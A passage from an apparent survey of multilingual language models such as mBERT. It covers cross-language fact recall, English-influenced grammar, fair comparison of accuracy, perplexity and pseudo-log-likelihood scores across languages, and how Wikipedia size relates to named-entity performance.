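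*X-FACTR* (Jiang, Anastasopoulos and colleagues, 2020) is a harder test in 23 languages. The researchers wrote the templates by hand and made the words agree grammatically, so that the Spanish for "founded" is feminine when the subject is a company. Answers could be any length, and the model had no list to choose from. Because the model wasn't told how many subwords the answer had, the program tried different numbers of blanks, up to five or ten depending on the language, and kept the model's most confident answer.

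mBERT got 13.6% right in English and under 5% in Marathi and Yoruba. Giving it the correct number of blanks raised accuracy by 75% on average, but it still stayed below 20%. Jiang and colleagues then sorted a sample of answers in three languages by hand. The percentages are shares of all answers, including correct ones.

| What mBERT answered | English | Spanish | Greek |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right answer | 19.9% | 16.7% | 12.0% |
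| A repeat of the subject ("The capital of Bali is Bali") | 22.2% | 24.6% | 25.1% |
| A wrong name | 16.7% | 29.1% | 18.7% |
| Words with no information ("Switzerland is named after him") | 18.2% | 9.8% | 26.8% |
| The wrong kind of thing (a date instead of a language) | 7.9% | 6.1% | 0.0% |
| Something related (a country instead of a town in it) | 7.1% | 1.7% | 1.9% |
| A non-word or stray symbols | 5.6% | 8.3% | 11.7% |
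| A right answer missing from the key, or in the wrong grammatical form | 2.4% | 3.7% | 3.8% |

Repeating the subject is about equally common in all three languages. Greek stands out for answers that could not be right for any question of the type, since uninformative words and non-words together make up 38% of its answers, against 24% in English and 18% in Spanish. This is the trouble that mBERT had with ordinary Finnish sentences, so a low score for facts in Greek partly reflects bad Greek. The wrong names also show the drift towards the question's language: a common wrong answer to Greek questions about places was Athens. (Spanish questions about musicians mostly got "flute", which is harder to explain.)

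mBERT recalls different facts in different languages. Of the facts it recalled in at least one language, it recalled about half in only one and just 3% in more than five. Most of that 3% came from questions that contain their own answer. Even English and Dutch, the two languages with the most in common, shared only 34% of their correct answers.

English is ahead on average, but mBERT gets some answers right in another language that it gets wrong in English. When asked in English who develops the messaging service Tencent QQ, mBERT answered "QQ". In Chinese it correctly answered "Tencent", probably because the company comes up more often in Chinese text.

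Jiang and colleagues tried to connect the languages by training mBERT further on Wikipedia sentences with some names swapped, so that a Greek sentence might contain "Obama" in English and an English sentence might contain a name in Greek. They compared this with further training on ordinary text. The table shows the percentage of Greek questions answered correctly.

| Model | Only Greek answers count | English answers count too |
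|---|---|---|
| Original mBERT | 4.5% | 5.0% |
| After more ordinary text | 11.5% | 12.7% |
| After text with swapped names | 9.3% | 18.4% |

About half of the last model's correct answers were in English. When asked in Greek what category theory is part of, the original model answered with the Greek word for "which", and the retrained one answered "mathematics" in English. For someone who wants answers in Greek, this is only a partial success, and retraining on ordinary text worked slightly better. French and Russian followed the same pattern. All the extra training text mentioned people and places from the test, which probably explains much of the improvement over the original model, as Jiang and colleagues acknowledge. Large chatbots can also reply in the wrong language. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English? (2025)* cites earlier work that found this fault in models centred on English.

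In X-FACTR, mBERT recalled facts better than the monolingual models in Dutch, Spanish and Greek, and worse in English, Russian, Chinese and Turkish. French was close to a tie, at 10.2% for mBERT and 10.4% for CamemBERT. In Greek, mBERT scored 6.8% with the better of two ways of filling the blanks, and GreekBERT scored 3.0%. In Russian, RuBERT scored 6.8% and mBERT 2.5%. Jiang and colleagues think these differences come mainly from the text each model was trained on.

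### Whose facts the tests ask about

Both tests drew their facts from a collection built by matching a database to the opening paragraphs of English Wikipedia articles, so they could not include facts that English Wikipedia leaves out. Keleg and Magdy checked 26 types of question about people and places, and found that 63.6% of the facts in the original English set behind Multilingual LAMA, and 62.7% of those in X-FACTR, concerned 21 Western countries. A model with good coverage of facts about Europe and North America would score well on such a test, and English might be the best language to ask in simply because the questions suit it.

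DLAMA tests this with facts taken directly from Wikidata, in roughly equal numbers for the two regions in each comparison. It pairs Western countries with Arab, Asian and South American countries in turn, with questions in English and in Arabic, Korean or Spanish, respectively. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Each Western row covers Western facts, using the same questions and languages as the row above it.

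| Facts | mBERT, regional language | Monolingual model, regional language | mBERT, English | English BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arab (Arabic questions) | 13.7% | 33.6% | 21.2% | 27.5% |
| Western | 15.1% | 23.0% | 37.7% | 31.3% |
| Asian (Korean questions) | 16.4% | 22.1% | 33.0% | 38.3% |
| Western | 28.5% | 19.5% | 39.9% | 31.9% |
| South American (Spanish questions) | 25.4% | 16.0% | 27.0% | 26.9% |
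| Western | 33.8% | 26.5% | 37.6% | 31.3% |

mBERT did better on Western facts in all six comparisons, although in Arabic the difference was small. The Arabic and Korean models did better on the facts from their own region. The pattern is not perfect, since the Spanish model BETO did better on Western facts, and English BERT did better on Asian ones. Some sets are also easier to guess than others. Every Arab country in the set has Arabic as an official language, for instance, so one answer covers all of them.

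Comparing languages within a row is safer, because the facts are identical. On Arab facts, mBERT got 21.2% right in English and 13.7% in Arabic. On Asian facts, it got 33.0% in English and 16.4% in Korean. The skew that Keleg and Magdy found makes the older tests unfair to non-Western facts, but it can't be the whole reason mBERT recalls less in Arabic or Korean. Some of the remaining gap could come from awkward wording, because the templates were adapted from Multilingual LAMA's automatic translations. But when Kassner and colleagues had native speakers correct their German, Hindi and Japanese templates, scores rose by at most a little over one point.

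### How a fact gets into a language

A small language would gain a lot if mBERT could learn a fact from English Wikipedia and use it in, say, Albanian. Zhao, Yoshinaga and Oba (2024) looked for cases of this in *Tracing the Roots of Facts in Multilingual Language Models*. For each fact that mBERT got right in a language, they searched that language's Wikipedia for a passage containing both the subject and the answer. If they found none, mBERT might have learned the fact in another language.

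There were many such facts, but most were easy to guess. In some, the answer was part of the question, as in "Sega Sports R&D is owned by Sega". In others, a name suggested it, as with the native language of Go Hyeon-jeong (Korean). The remaining facts, such as which network first broadcast the series *Crime & Punishment* (NBC), are the best evidence that knowledge moved between languages. Albanian, Slovenian and Galician had some of them. Even these may be overcounted, because a text search misses names with a different spelling or case ending, and so can count a fact as absent from a Wikipedia that contains it.

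Zhao and colleagues also checked whether mBERT stores a fact in the same place for different languages. They recorded which of its neurons (the individual numbers that its layers compute) were unusually active when it filled in a fact correctly, and compared the 50 most active across languages. On average, two languages shared about 19 of the 50, an overlap of 0.24 (the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on either). For the question of where William Pitt the Younger worked, English and German had similar patterns, as did Indonesian and Malay, but the two pairs differed from each other.

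Researchers concluded that mBERT holds facts in three ways. It learns some facts separately in each language and stores them separately. It learns others in several languages and stores them in a common form. It learns a few in one language and can use them in another. This last kind would help small languages most.

Removing a fact from the training text directly tests where a model learned it, whereas a text search can only suggest the source. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) ran this test on a small English model that they trained further on Persian. The model was left-to-right rather than masked. In the strictest version, they took 500 facts and deleted every Persian sentence that mentioned the subject of any of them. If the model could still answer in Persian, it must have used its English knowledge or guessed.

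Each question had four wrong answers close to the right one to reduce guessing, such as other Iranian cities for an Iranian's birthplace. Most of the facts that the model knew in English did not carry over to Persian. On facts about Persian subjects, it did little better than chance, which is 20% with five candidates, unless the subject was very common in the English text. With randomly chosen wrong answers, the model seemed to transfer much more, because it could match a Persian name to the only Iranian city on the list. Deleting the sentences that contained both subject and answer was not enough to keep a fact from the model, which could still pick it up from other sentences.

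English and Persian use different scripts and have almost no vocabulary in common, so more similar languages may share more. Still, the result fits those for mBERT, where half of the facts turned up in only one language.

### Spanish and Greek with an English accent

The drift and the gaps in recall concern an answer's content, but multilingual training can also affect its grammar, even when every word is correct. Spanish speakers usually leave out a subject pronoun when the verb makes it clear, so "Habita en Perú" means "He lives in Peru", while English requires the pronoun. In Greek the subject can come before or after the verb, while in English it nearly always comes first. Papadimitriou, Lopez and Jurafsky (2022), in *Multilingual BERT has an accent*, tested whether mBERT prefers the English-like option in both languages.

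They took real sentences from collections marked up for grammar. The Spanish ones had 283 sentences with a subject pronoun and 2,656 without, and the Greek ones had 1,446 with the subject first and 425 with the verb first. In each sentence they chose one word to represent the construction (the main verb in Spanish, and whichever of subject and verb came first in Greek) and recorded the model's score for it. Then they calculated a ratio for each model:

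r = (average score in English-like sentences) / (average score in the other sentences)

A high ratio does not show an accent by itself, since a pronoun may be the right choice in many contexts. The study therefore compared mBERT with a monolingual model in each language, BETO for Spanish and GreekBERT for Greek, and assumed that these models have roughly a native speaker's balance. mBERT's ratio was significantly higher in both languages.

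One weakness is that the ratio uses the model's raw scores, before softmax turns them into probabilities. Adding 5 to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores, but it changes the ratio. For example, scores of 10 and 8 give 1.25, while scores of 15 and 13 give 1.15. Two models that make identical predictions could therefore get different ratios, and it is hard to know how much of mBERT's difference comes from this.

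The cause of the accent is also uncertain. English may have shaped the representations that all the languages share, or the accent may come from the Spanish and Greek training text, which includes Wikipedia text that people translated from English. Papadimitriou and colleagues say they can't tell from their experiment which explanation is right. They expect the accent to make little difference to tasks such as classifying text, so it would not show up in fine-tuned scores. Their method also needs a good monolingual model for comparison, so it can't be used for the languages with the least text.

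In X-FACTR, mBERT recalled facts better than the monolingual models in three languages, including Greek and Spanish, where it was compared with the same GreekBERT and BETO. So mBERT can recall more facts than a Spanish model even though its grammar is less Spanish, at least by this measure.

Nakai, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *I play of the cello*, tested 39 newer models on 5,583 pairs of sentences in seven languages. Each pair has one natural sentence and one that copies another language's construction. The French for "I play the cello" is "Je joue du violoncelle", literally "I play of the cello", and the copy of the English is "Je joue le violoncelle", which a French speaker would reject. A model passes if it gives the natural sentence the higher score, calculated as

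score(S) = [log p(S) − log p_words(S)] / length of S

Here p(S) is the probability of the whole sentence, and p_words(S) is the probability it would have if each word appeared independently at its usual frequency. Subtracting the second keeps a sentence from scoring higher just because its words are common, and dividing by the length makes long and short sentences comparable. Since the score uses probabilities, it avoids the problem with raw scores.

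Models often preferred the sentence that copied a construction from another language, though less often in English than in other languages. That could just mean they are worse at other languages, so Nakai and colleagues also compared Japanese sentences with constructions copied from English, German, Swedish, French, Portuguese and Chinese. The models had more trouble rejecting the copies from English than those from the other five, which is much better evidence of a bias towards English. The overall failure rates need more caution, since the researchers chose the constructions partly because a multilingual model got them wrong.

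A multilingual model's answers can read more like translations in languages with plenty of text than in languages with little. *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models (2026)* found fewer signs of translation in generated Greek and Pashto than in generated Spanish and German. The paper suggests that Spanish and German have more translated text in the training data because people so often translate between them and English. It also points out that Greek and Pashto have very flexible word order, which leaves fewer ways to sound wrong. If translated training text is the main cause, collecting more text in a language will not solve the problem when much of that text was translated from English.

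## How can prediction quality be compared fairly across languages?

mBERT fills blanks worse in Finnish than in English, but the gap comes partly from the model, partly from the language and partly from the method of scoring. Each of the usual measures can make one language look better or worse for reasons unrelated to how well the model knows it.

### Counting correct guesses

Masked-token accuracy is the share of hidden tokens for which the model's top prediction is the original token. It is hard to compare across languages because a token may be a whole word in one language and a third of a word in another. Suppose a model predicts each token correctly 60% of the time, independently of the others. It gets 60% of one-token words right, 36% of two-token words, 22% of three-token words (0.6³) and 8% of five-token words. Its token accuracy is 60% in every case, so two languages with the same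 score can differ widely in the share of whole words predicted correctly.

Token accuracy can also overstate prediction quality in languages with long words, because hiding tokens at random leaves more words only partly hidden, and their missing pieces are easy to guess.

Scoring whole words, as Feldman and colleagues did, deals with both problems. But they excluded words of more than six pieces, which left only 108 Turkish test words for mBERT and 152 for XLM-R, compared with about 300 in the other languages. The excluded words were the longest, so the Turkish test was easier than it should have been, yet mBERT still scored close to zero.

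To allow for synonyms, Feldman and colleagues also counted a word as correct if it was among the model's top five predictions. This raised mBERT's score from 14% to 28% in German, from 22% to 40% in English and from 28% to 40% in Russian. English scored almost six points below Russian on the strict count but the same on the looser one. With about 300 words per language, each score has a margin of error of roughly five points, so neither count reliably ranks these two languages.

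Some researchers use the mean reciprocal rank instead, which gives a masked token 1 point if the model ranks the original token first, ½ if second, ⅓ if third, and so on. The score depends on vocabulary size, since a larger vocabulary has more entries that can rank above the right one. This puts mBERT, with about 120,000 entries, at a disadvantage against a single-language model with 30,000.

### Perplexity, and what to divide by

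Accuracy ignores how much probability the model gave to the right answer, which perplexity takes into account. Written out for a text of n tokens, it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ ln p(tᵢ))

where p(tᵢ) is the probability the model gave to token i. Because the formula divides by n, a model can improve its perplexity just by cutting the text into more pieces. The table compares two invented models on "The doctor examined the old man.", which has 32 characters including spaces and the full stop.

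| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 7 | 14 |
| Average loss per token | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Perplexity | 20.1 | 7.4 |
| Total loss | 21 | 28 |
| Loss per character | 0.66 | 0.88 |

B looks much better per token but has the higher total loss. If both models read from left to right, A gives the whole sentence a probability about 1,100 times higher (e⁷). The rule is to divide the total loss by a count that depends only on the text, such as its number of characters, and not on the model's vocabulary. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026) traces this rule to work by Sabrina Mielke in 2019. Researchers often ignore it. *Exploring Cross-Lingual Knowledge Transfer via Transliteration-Based MLM Fine-Tuning* (Khisa, Lia and colleagues, 2025) compared encoders on Chakma, a language of Bangladesh, India and Myanmar, and scored each model on its own tokens. One model had the best accuracy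 and another had the best perplexity.

Dividing by characters works within one language. Between languages it fails, because writing systems pack different amounts of meaning into a character. Suppose three models are equally good, and each has a total loss of 21 on its own language's version of the sentence about the doctor:

| Version | Characters | Bytes | Loss per character | Loss per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
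| English: The doctor examined the old man. | 32 | 32 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Russian: Врач осмотрел старика. | 22 | 41 | 0.95 | 0.51 |
| Chinese: 医生检查了那位老人。 | 10 | 30 | 2.10 | 0.70 |

Computers store text in bytes, using two for a Cyrillic letter and three for a Chinese character. English scores best per character, Russian scores best per byte, and Chinese scores worst on both, although the three models are equally good by construction.

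*Apples to Apples?* (2026) tested whether this happens with real models by comparing 50 small left-to-right models, one for each combination of ten languages and five vocabulary sizes. All were trained on translations of the same text, about 20 million words per language. Chinese ranked last on both loss per character and loss per byte. Perplexity mostly ranked the models by vocabulary size, with the smallest vocabularies first regardless of language. The rank correlation between the number of bytes in a language's text and its loss per byte was −0.94, so ranking languages by loss per byte was close to ranking them by byte count.

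The same paper also tested BLOOM, a large multilingual model whose training mixture is public, in four languages. BLOOM had little Russian in its training text, yet Russian got the best perplexity of the four. The tokenizer broke the unfamiliar text into many small pieces, some of which are very easy to predict. For example, the first byte of a Russian letter has only two possible values. Chinese had the second-largest share of the four in BLOOM's training text but came last per character and per byte.

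*Apples to Apples?* recommends comparing the total loss on sentences that mean the same in every language, without dividing it by any measure of length. In the 50 small models, this total had no significant correlation with the number of characters, bytes or tokens, and in BLOOM it ranked the languages in order of their share of the training text. The first result is weaker than the second, because a test on only ten languages can easily miss a moderate correlation.

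Papers disagree about whether even this comparison is fair. A sentence has many possible translations, and a model's loss differs between them. *Form and Meaning in Intrinsic Multilingual Evaluations* (2026) scored several German versions of the same English sentences. Averages over each full set of versions ranked English and German consistently. But when the paper split each sentence's versions into a better-scoring set and a worse-scoring set, the ranking became inconsistent on every measure. *Apples to Apples?* repeated this with independent translations, leaving out free paraphrases, and found that English had a lower total loss than German in every set. The ranking was unstable with 100 sentences or fewer and settled at around 500. Both papers ran these tests only on English and German.

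*Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology* (2025) objects, more basically, that translations are still different texts, segmented in different ways. *Apples to Apples?* partly concedes this, noting that some languages may need more information to express the same content, in which case the total loss reflects the language as well as the model. A higher total in Finnish than in English therefore doesn't prove that a model is worse at Finnish. Comparing two models on the same Finnish sentences is much safer.

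### Scoring a sentence with a masked model

Those experiments used left-to-right models, for which the losses on the tokens add up to the loss on the sentence. A masked model has no such total, because it predicts each word from the words on both sides. Salazar, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Masked Language Model Scoring*, popularised a substitute, the pseudo-log-likelihood (PLL). The program makes one copy of the sentence for each token, hides that token, and adds up the log-probabilities of the hidden tokens:

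PLL(S) = Σ ln p(tᵢ | all the other tokens of S)

The pseudo-perplexity of a text is exp(−PLL / N), where PLL is the sum of the pseudo-log-likelihoods of its sentences and N is the number of tokens.

A PLL is not the logarithm of a probability. Salazar and colleagues give the example of "San Francisco". GPT-2, which predicts from left to right, gives "San" a log-probability of −7.7 and "Francisco" −0.9, for a total of −8.7. RoBERTa predicts each word with the other visible, and its total is −1.0. This can be useful for ranking translations or speech transcripts, since a PLL doesn't penalise a rare name that fits.

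The same thing happens inside a word, where it does more harm. English BERT splits "souvenir" into "so", "uven" and "ir", and each piece is easy to guess when the other two are visible. Kauf and Ivanova (2023), in *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring*, proposed two corrections. One hides all the pieces of the word every time. The other goes from left to right, hiding the current piece and the later ones but showing the earlier ones. The probabilities in this table are invented:

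| What the program hides | "so" | "uven" | "ir" | Product for the word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the current piece (original method) | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 88% |
| The current piece and later ones | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.99 | 1.2% |
| All three pieces | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.003% |

The original method makes "souvenir" look almost certain. Hiding every piece makes it look too unlikely, because the model must guess the ending without knowing the beginning. The left-to-right version follows the usual rule for multiplying probabilities, and 1.2% is a sensible estimate of the chance of the whole word.

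Kauf and Ivanova tested all three on short English sentences in which BERT split about a fifth of the words. Under the original method, sentences with more tokens tended to get better scores, when they should have got worse ones. Both corrections fixed this, and the left-to-right one agreed best with GPT-2's scores and with word frequency. It also did best on a grammar test for all four models, but beat the original method by at most 1.3 points.

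English is an easy case because most of its words are not split into pieces. If mBERT splits a Finnish word into four pieces and a Finnish BERT keeps it as one token, the original method will unfairly give mBERT a far better score for that word. The left-to-right correction should remove most of this advantage, but Kauf and Ivanova tested it only on English and warn that it may not work for languages with many pieces per word.

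Salazar and colleagues suggest computing pseudo-perplexity per word instead of per token when two models have different vocabularies. This is reasonable within a language, and in their English experiments a lower pseudo-perplexity per word went with fewer speech recognition errors. Between languages, dividing by words has the same problem as dividing by characters, because languages differ in how much information a word carries.

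Another option is to use the scores in a task and measure the result. Salazar and colleagues had a translation system propose 100 German versions of each English sentence and used PLLs to help pick one. They rated the choices with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale of 0 to 100. The system scored 30.4 without a masked model, at most 30.5 with mBERT, and 31.3 with a German BERT. Vocabulary size matters much less here, because each model only ranks German sentences against one another and the results are compared using BLEU.

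### Choosing the grammatical sentence

A minimal pair is two sentences that differ in one detail, such as "The author laughs" and "The author laugh". The model passes if it scores the grammatical sentence higher, and random guessing is right 50% of the time. Because both sentences are in the same language and are nearly the same length, the test avoids most of the problems with units.

CLAMS, the verb-form test from *Cross-Linguistic Syntactic Evaluation of Word Prediction Models*, adapts English sentences to French, German, Hebrew and Russian. The table gives the percentage of pairs that mBERT got right.

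| What the sentence contains | English | French | German | Hebrew | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and verb only | 100 | 100 | 95 | 70 | 65 |
| Two short verb phrases ("swims and smiles") | 100 | 100 | 97 | 91 | 80 |
| "The officers that love the chef *are* old" | 88 | 57 | 73 | 61 | 70 |
| "The senator that the executives love *laughs*" | 87 | 86 | 93 | 55 | 67 |
| "The consultants behind the executive *smile*" | 92 | 57 | 95 | 62 | 56 |
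| Average | 93 | 80 | 91 | 68 | 68 |

Hebrew and Russian score far below English, but these scores are less reliable than they look. The test skipped verbs missing from mBERT's vocabulary, which left only 20 pairs for the simplest Hebrew sentences. The 70% score for those sentences is 14 out of 20, with a margin of error of about 20 points. The other rows have hundreds or thousands of pairs, but these are combinations of the same few nouns and verbs. Skipping verbs also favours languages whose verbs mBERT often splits, since only the common, unsplit ones remain.

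The sentences themselves don't seem to be the problem. In the same study, small monolingual LSTMs (an older type of model that reads from left to right), each trained on 80 million tokens of Wikipedia, got 95% in Hebrew and 91% in Russian on the simplest sentences, and they were tested on a fuller set of verbs than mBERT was. Simple agreement in Hebrew can evidently be learned from a moderate amount of text.

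Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025) extended the method to 101 languages and 128,321 pairs in *MultiBLiMP 1.0*. They took real sentences from Universal Dependencies and used databases of word forms to automatically swap a verb or participle for one with the wrong number, person or gender. Automatic swaps are risky because a change that makes a sentence ungrammatical in one language may be acceptable in another. In Turkish, for example, a plural subject can take a singular verb, and in the sentences they counted it did so 84% of the time when the subject came first. A test that treated the singular verb as an error would wrongly penalize a model for preferring it. They therefore checked how often subject and verb agree in each language, and dropped the cases where the rate was clearly below 90%.

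Jumelet and colleagues tested 42 large left-to-right models and no masked ones, so MultiBLiMP doesn't show how mBERT would do, but its results are still useful for judging the method. The best multilingual models, with 27 and 70 billion parameters, averaged 90.2%. Goldfish, a set of single-language models with 125 million parameters each, did significantly better than all of them in 14 languages. The models were also more likely to choose the wrong verb when the tokenizer split the right one into more pieces, so vocabulary still affects the score. With a masked model and the original PLL method, the bias could be reversed, since extra pieces inflate the score.

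*Apples to Apples?* points out that the number of pairs per language ranges from 7 in Gujarati to 4,615 in Old Russian, and that one wrong answer in Gujarati lowers the score by 14 points. The test may also be too easy to separate good models. *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026) calls it fairly simple because the Goldfish models average 95.8% on European languages. The task also differs between languages, since Chinese verbs never change with the subject, while Swahili has about ten noun classes.

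Comparing scores across separate test sets is worse still. *RuBLiMP* (2024) tested 17 multilingual models on six sets of minimal pairs. The pairs came from filled-in templates, translated English material, examples in linguistics articles and altered real sentences, so a score of 85% may mean quite different things on two of these sets. People score only 88.6% on BLiMP, the English set the others are named after, and Salazar and colleagues got 84.2% from the smaller English BERT.

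Simple baselines help interpret the scores. *BLiMPPI* (2026) tests models in 33 languages on words like "ever" and "any", which need a negation or a question nearby. It compares five families of large models with 5-gram models, which use only the few preceding words, and with Goldfish models, which were trained on just 100 MB of text. The versions of Llama and Qwen with 8 and 14 billion parameters did no better than the Goldfish models.

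### Facts, with and without a list of answers

Multilingual LAMA is a typed test, in which the model chooses from a list of suitable answers. X-FACTR is untyped and has no list, so its scores also depend on whether the model can produce a proper word, as mBERT's Greek answers showed. Typed scores isolate factual knowledge better, but they depend on the length of the list, which may be shorter for a language in which many names lack a translation. A random guess is right 10% of the time with 10 candidates and 1% of the time with 100.

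Researchers often divide a model's score in a language by its English score on the same facts, as Kassner and colleagues did. Using the same facts matters because those translated into a small language may be the famous ones. But the ratio doesn't show how accurate the model is. A model that scores 20% in English and 10% in Yoruba has a ratio of 50%, while one that scores 6% and 5% has a ratio of 83% despite being worse in both languages.

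Lucky guesses also distort the ratio. Suppose always giving the most common answer would score 20% in both languages, and a model scores 40% in English and 30% in the other language. The ratio of its scores is 75%, but it beats the baseline by 20 points in English and 10 in the other language, a ratio of 50%.

### Scores after fine-tuning

Fine-tuned tasks add three more differences between languages. One is the number of labelled examples. If the English tagger trained on 12,000 sentences and the Maltese one on 1,000, part of the gap between their scores comes from the difference in labelled data. Capping every language at the same number of examples removes this difference, but it lowers the scores of languages that have more.

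The source of the test data can also make a comparison unfair. WikiAnn, a widely used dataset for finding names in text in many languages, consists of automatically labeled Wikipedia sentences. mBERT was pretrained on Wikipedia, so its training data may include the test sentences, and in a small language it would have processed them many times. The pretraining text doesn't include the labels, but exposure to the sentences may still give mBERT an advantage over a monolingual model trained on news.

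The last difference is test difficulty. Treebanks (collections of sentences annotated for grammar, such as those in Universal Dependencies) cover different kinds of text and apply annotation rules somewhat differently. Translated exams avoid some of these differences but can contain translation errors. Exams written locally, such as the Korean and Indonesian versions of a common knowledge test, have questions that differ in difficulty.

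Comparing each score with a trivial baseline, such as always predicting the most common label, helps a little. Suppose a model scores 95% in a language where the baseline scores 50%, and 90% in a language where the baseline scores 85%. The model makes 90% fewer errors than the baseline in the first language, but only a third fewer in the second.

### Testing a model on one's own language

Someone choosing a model for Latvian, say, needs to know which model predicts Latvian best, and that is easier to measure than whether mBERT is worse at Latvian than at English. A small test can settle it:

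1. Collect at least 500 sentences and use the same ones for every model. For comparisons with other languages, FLORES-200 has translations of the same sentences in more than 200 languages, and the Parallel Universal Dependencies treebanks have 1,000 sentences each. Translations may favour a model with an English accent, so add some text that people wrote in the language, preferably after the models finished training, so that none of them can have memorised it.
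2. Hide one whole word in each sentence, with all its pieces, and choose the words before looking at any model's vocabulary. Keep the long words. If the program can't handle a word for one model, count it as wrong or drop it for all of them.
3. Count exact matches and matches among the five best guesses. To compare probabilities as well, use the left-to-right version of PLL and add up the total over the same text.
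4. Run a monolingual model on the same blanks. If none exists, a single-language model of another kind, such as a Goldfish, can still serve as a comparison on minimal pairs.
5. Run a simple baseline, such as always guessing the most common word, or an n-gram model trained on the language's Wikipedia. A multilingual model that barely beats this has learned little of the language.
6. Have a fluent speaker read 50 to 100 wrong answers from each model, without knowing which model produced them, and sort them into acceptable words, unsuitable words, copies and gibberish. The speaker should also check the test sentences and any minimal pairs, since that is how a problem like the Turkish verbs comes to light.

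The fourth step is also the best way to compare languages, because the monolingual score roughly indicates how hard each language is. In a cloze test by Pyysalo and colleagues, mBERT reached 80% of the monolingual model's score in English and 47% in Finnish. These shares still depend on how good each monolingual model is.

With 500 blanks and a score near 20%, the margin of error is about 3.5 points either way. Two models tested on the same blanks can be compared more precisely by counting only the words that one model got right and the other got wrong. Suppose there are 90 of these, and the monolingual model was right on 60. If the models were equally good, we would expect it to get 45 right, give or take about 5, so 60 is very unlikely to be luck.

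## Which languages come out worst, and is lack of text the reason?

Wu and Dredze surveyed 99 of mBERT's 104 languages and found that the languages the model handles worst mostly have small Wikipedias. But English and Cebuano also do worse than expected, even though Cebuano has a very large Wikipedia.

The task was to find the names of people, places and organisations. Wu and Dredze fine-tuned mBERT in each language on WikiAnn, the set of automatically labelled Wikipedia sentences. They compared its scores with published scores for a system by WikiAnn's creators that used no pretrained language model. The scores are F1, which combines the share of real names that a system found with the share of its answers that were right, on a scale of 0 to 100. The table gives the average for each size group.

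| Size of Wikipedia file | Languages | Examples | No pretrained model | mBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6–11 MB | 4 | Yoruba, Sicilian | 93.1 | 82.2 |
| 11–22 MB | 6 | Sundanese, Malagasy | 91.6 | 81.3 |
| 22–44 MB | 19 | Punjabi, Icelandic | 83.2 | 77.4 |
| 44–88 MB | 12 | Afrikaans, Welsh | 88.0 | 85.8 |
| 88–177 MB | 15 | Latvian, Hindi | 86.6 | 91.0 |
| 177–354 MB | 15 | Danish, Greek | 84.7 | 91.3 |
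| 354–707 MB | 10 | Finnish, Turkish | 91.4 | 92.3 |
| 0.7–1.4 GB | 7 | Swedish, Arabic | 92.5 | 92.8 |
| 1.4–2.8 GB | 6 | Japanese, Cebuano | 89.1 | 84.3 |
| 2.8–5.7 GB | 4 | German, Russian | 91.6 | 90.8 |
| Over 11 GB | 1 | English | 91.8 | 84.6 |

mBERT did clearly worse than the older system in the 29 languages with files under 44 MB. It did better in the middle of the range, by as much as 6.6 points, and then fell behind again at the top. The averages hide a wide spread. mBERT's lowest scores were in Kannada (53.5), Gujarati (55.4) and Punjabi (59.4). It was furthest behind in Western Punjabi, with 63.4 against 90.8. But in Burmese, whose file is also under 44 MB, it beat the older system by almost 19 points, and in Luxembourgish by 9.

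The older system scored surprisingly high on some tiny Wikipedias, such as 99.4 in Chechen and 98.5 in Volapük, while mBERT got about 85 in both. Many of the test sentences there are probably formulaic, which makes names easy to find without knowing much of the language.

The evidence that mBERT does poorly in small languages also comes almost entirely from this one task. Wu and Dredze tested it on part-of-speech tagging and parsing (working out which words in a sentence depend on which), but that data covered only 54 languages, and Irish was the only one with a file under 44 MB. mBERT tagged 92.4% of Irish words correctly, against 90.6% for the comparison system.

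### Labelled sentences and the size of a Wikipedia

The table makes it look as if the size of a Wikipedia sets the score. But a language with a small Wikipedia also has few labelled examples in WikiAnn, sometimes only 100 sentences. To separate the two, Wu and Dredze fitted a formula to the mBERT scores:

F1 = a + b × log₂(labelled examples) + c × log₂(size of Wikipedia)

Because of the logarithms, *b* and *c* give the change in score associated with a doubling of the corresponding factor. The table shows the results for each factor alone and for both together.

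| Factors in the formula | Twice the labelled examples | Twice the Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled examples only | +3.5 points | |
| Size of Wikipedia only | | +1.5 points |
| Both | +2.9 points | −1.4 points |

A larger Wikipedia is associated with a better score when considered alone, but with a worse score once the formula includes labelled data. Suppose one language has 16 times (four doublings) as much Wikipedia text as another. The formula with Wikipedia size alone predicts that the first will score 6 points higher. The formula with both factors predicts that it will score 5.6 points lower if the two languages have equal numbers of labelled examples, and 6 points higher if it also has 16 times as many labelled examples. The two formulas agree only in the second case, which implies that a language with twice as much Wikipedia text has, on average, about twice as much labelled data.

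The minus sign is hard to take literally. Because the two factors rise and fall together, the sign can depend on a few unusual languages, such as English, Japanese and Cebuano, which all have a very large Wikipedia but a mediocre score. The regression does show that the plain correlation between Wikipedia size and score can't be read as the effect of pretraining text. Wu and Dredze say that their analysis can't identify the cause.

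To find out why a model does poorly in some languages, researchers have to compare models that differ in only one respect. They have done this for the amount of text, its quality and the number of languages that share a model. The evidence that mBERT trained too little on each language is weaker, because it comes mostly from comparisons between models that differ in several ways at once.

### More text

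Wikipedia is a small part of the text that exists in most languages. Wu and Dredze give the example of Mongolian, which has 6 million tokens in Wikipedia and 248 million in a cleaned set of pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. The larger amount would put Mongolian in the same size group as Swedish and Czech.

In *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale*, the paper that introduced XLM-R, Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) measured the effect of such an increase. They trained two single-language BERT models for each of seven languages, one on Wikipedia and the other on Common Crawl. The two models in each pair had the same design and vocabulary size. They tested the models on XNLI, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither, so guessing is right a third of the time.

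| Language | Trained on Wikipedia | Trained on web text | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 84.5% | 86.7% | 2.2 |
| French | 78.6% | 81.2% | 2.6 |
| German | 80.0% | 81.2% | 1.2 |
| Russian | 75.5% | 78.2% | 2.7 |
| Chinese | 77.7% | 79.5% | 1.8 |
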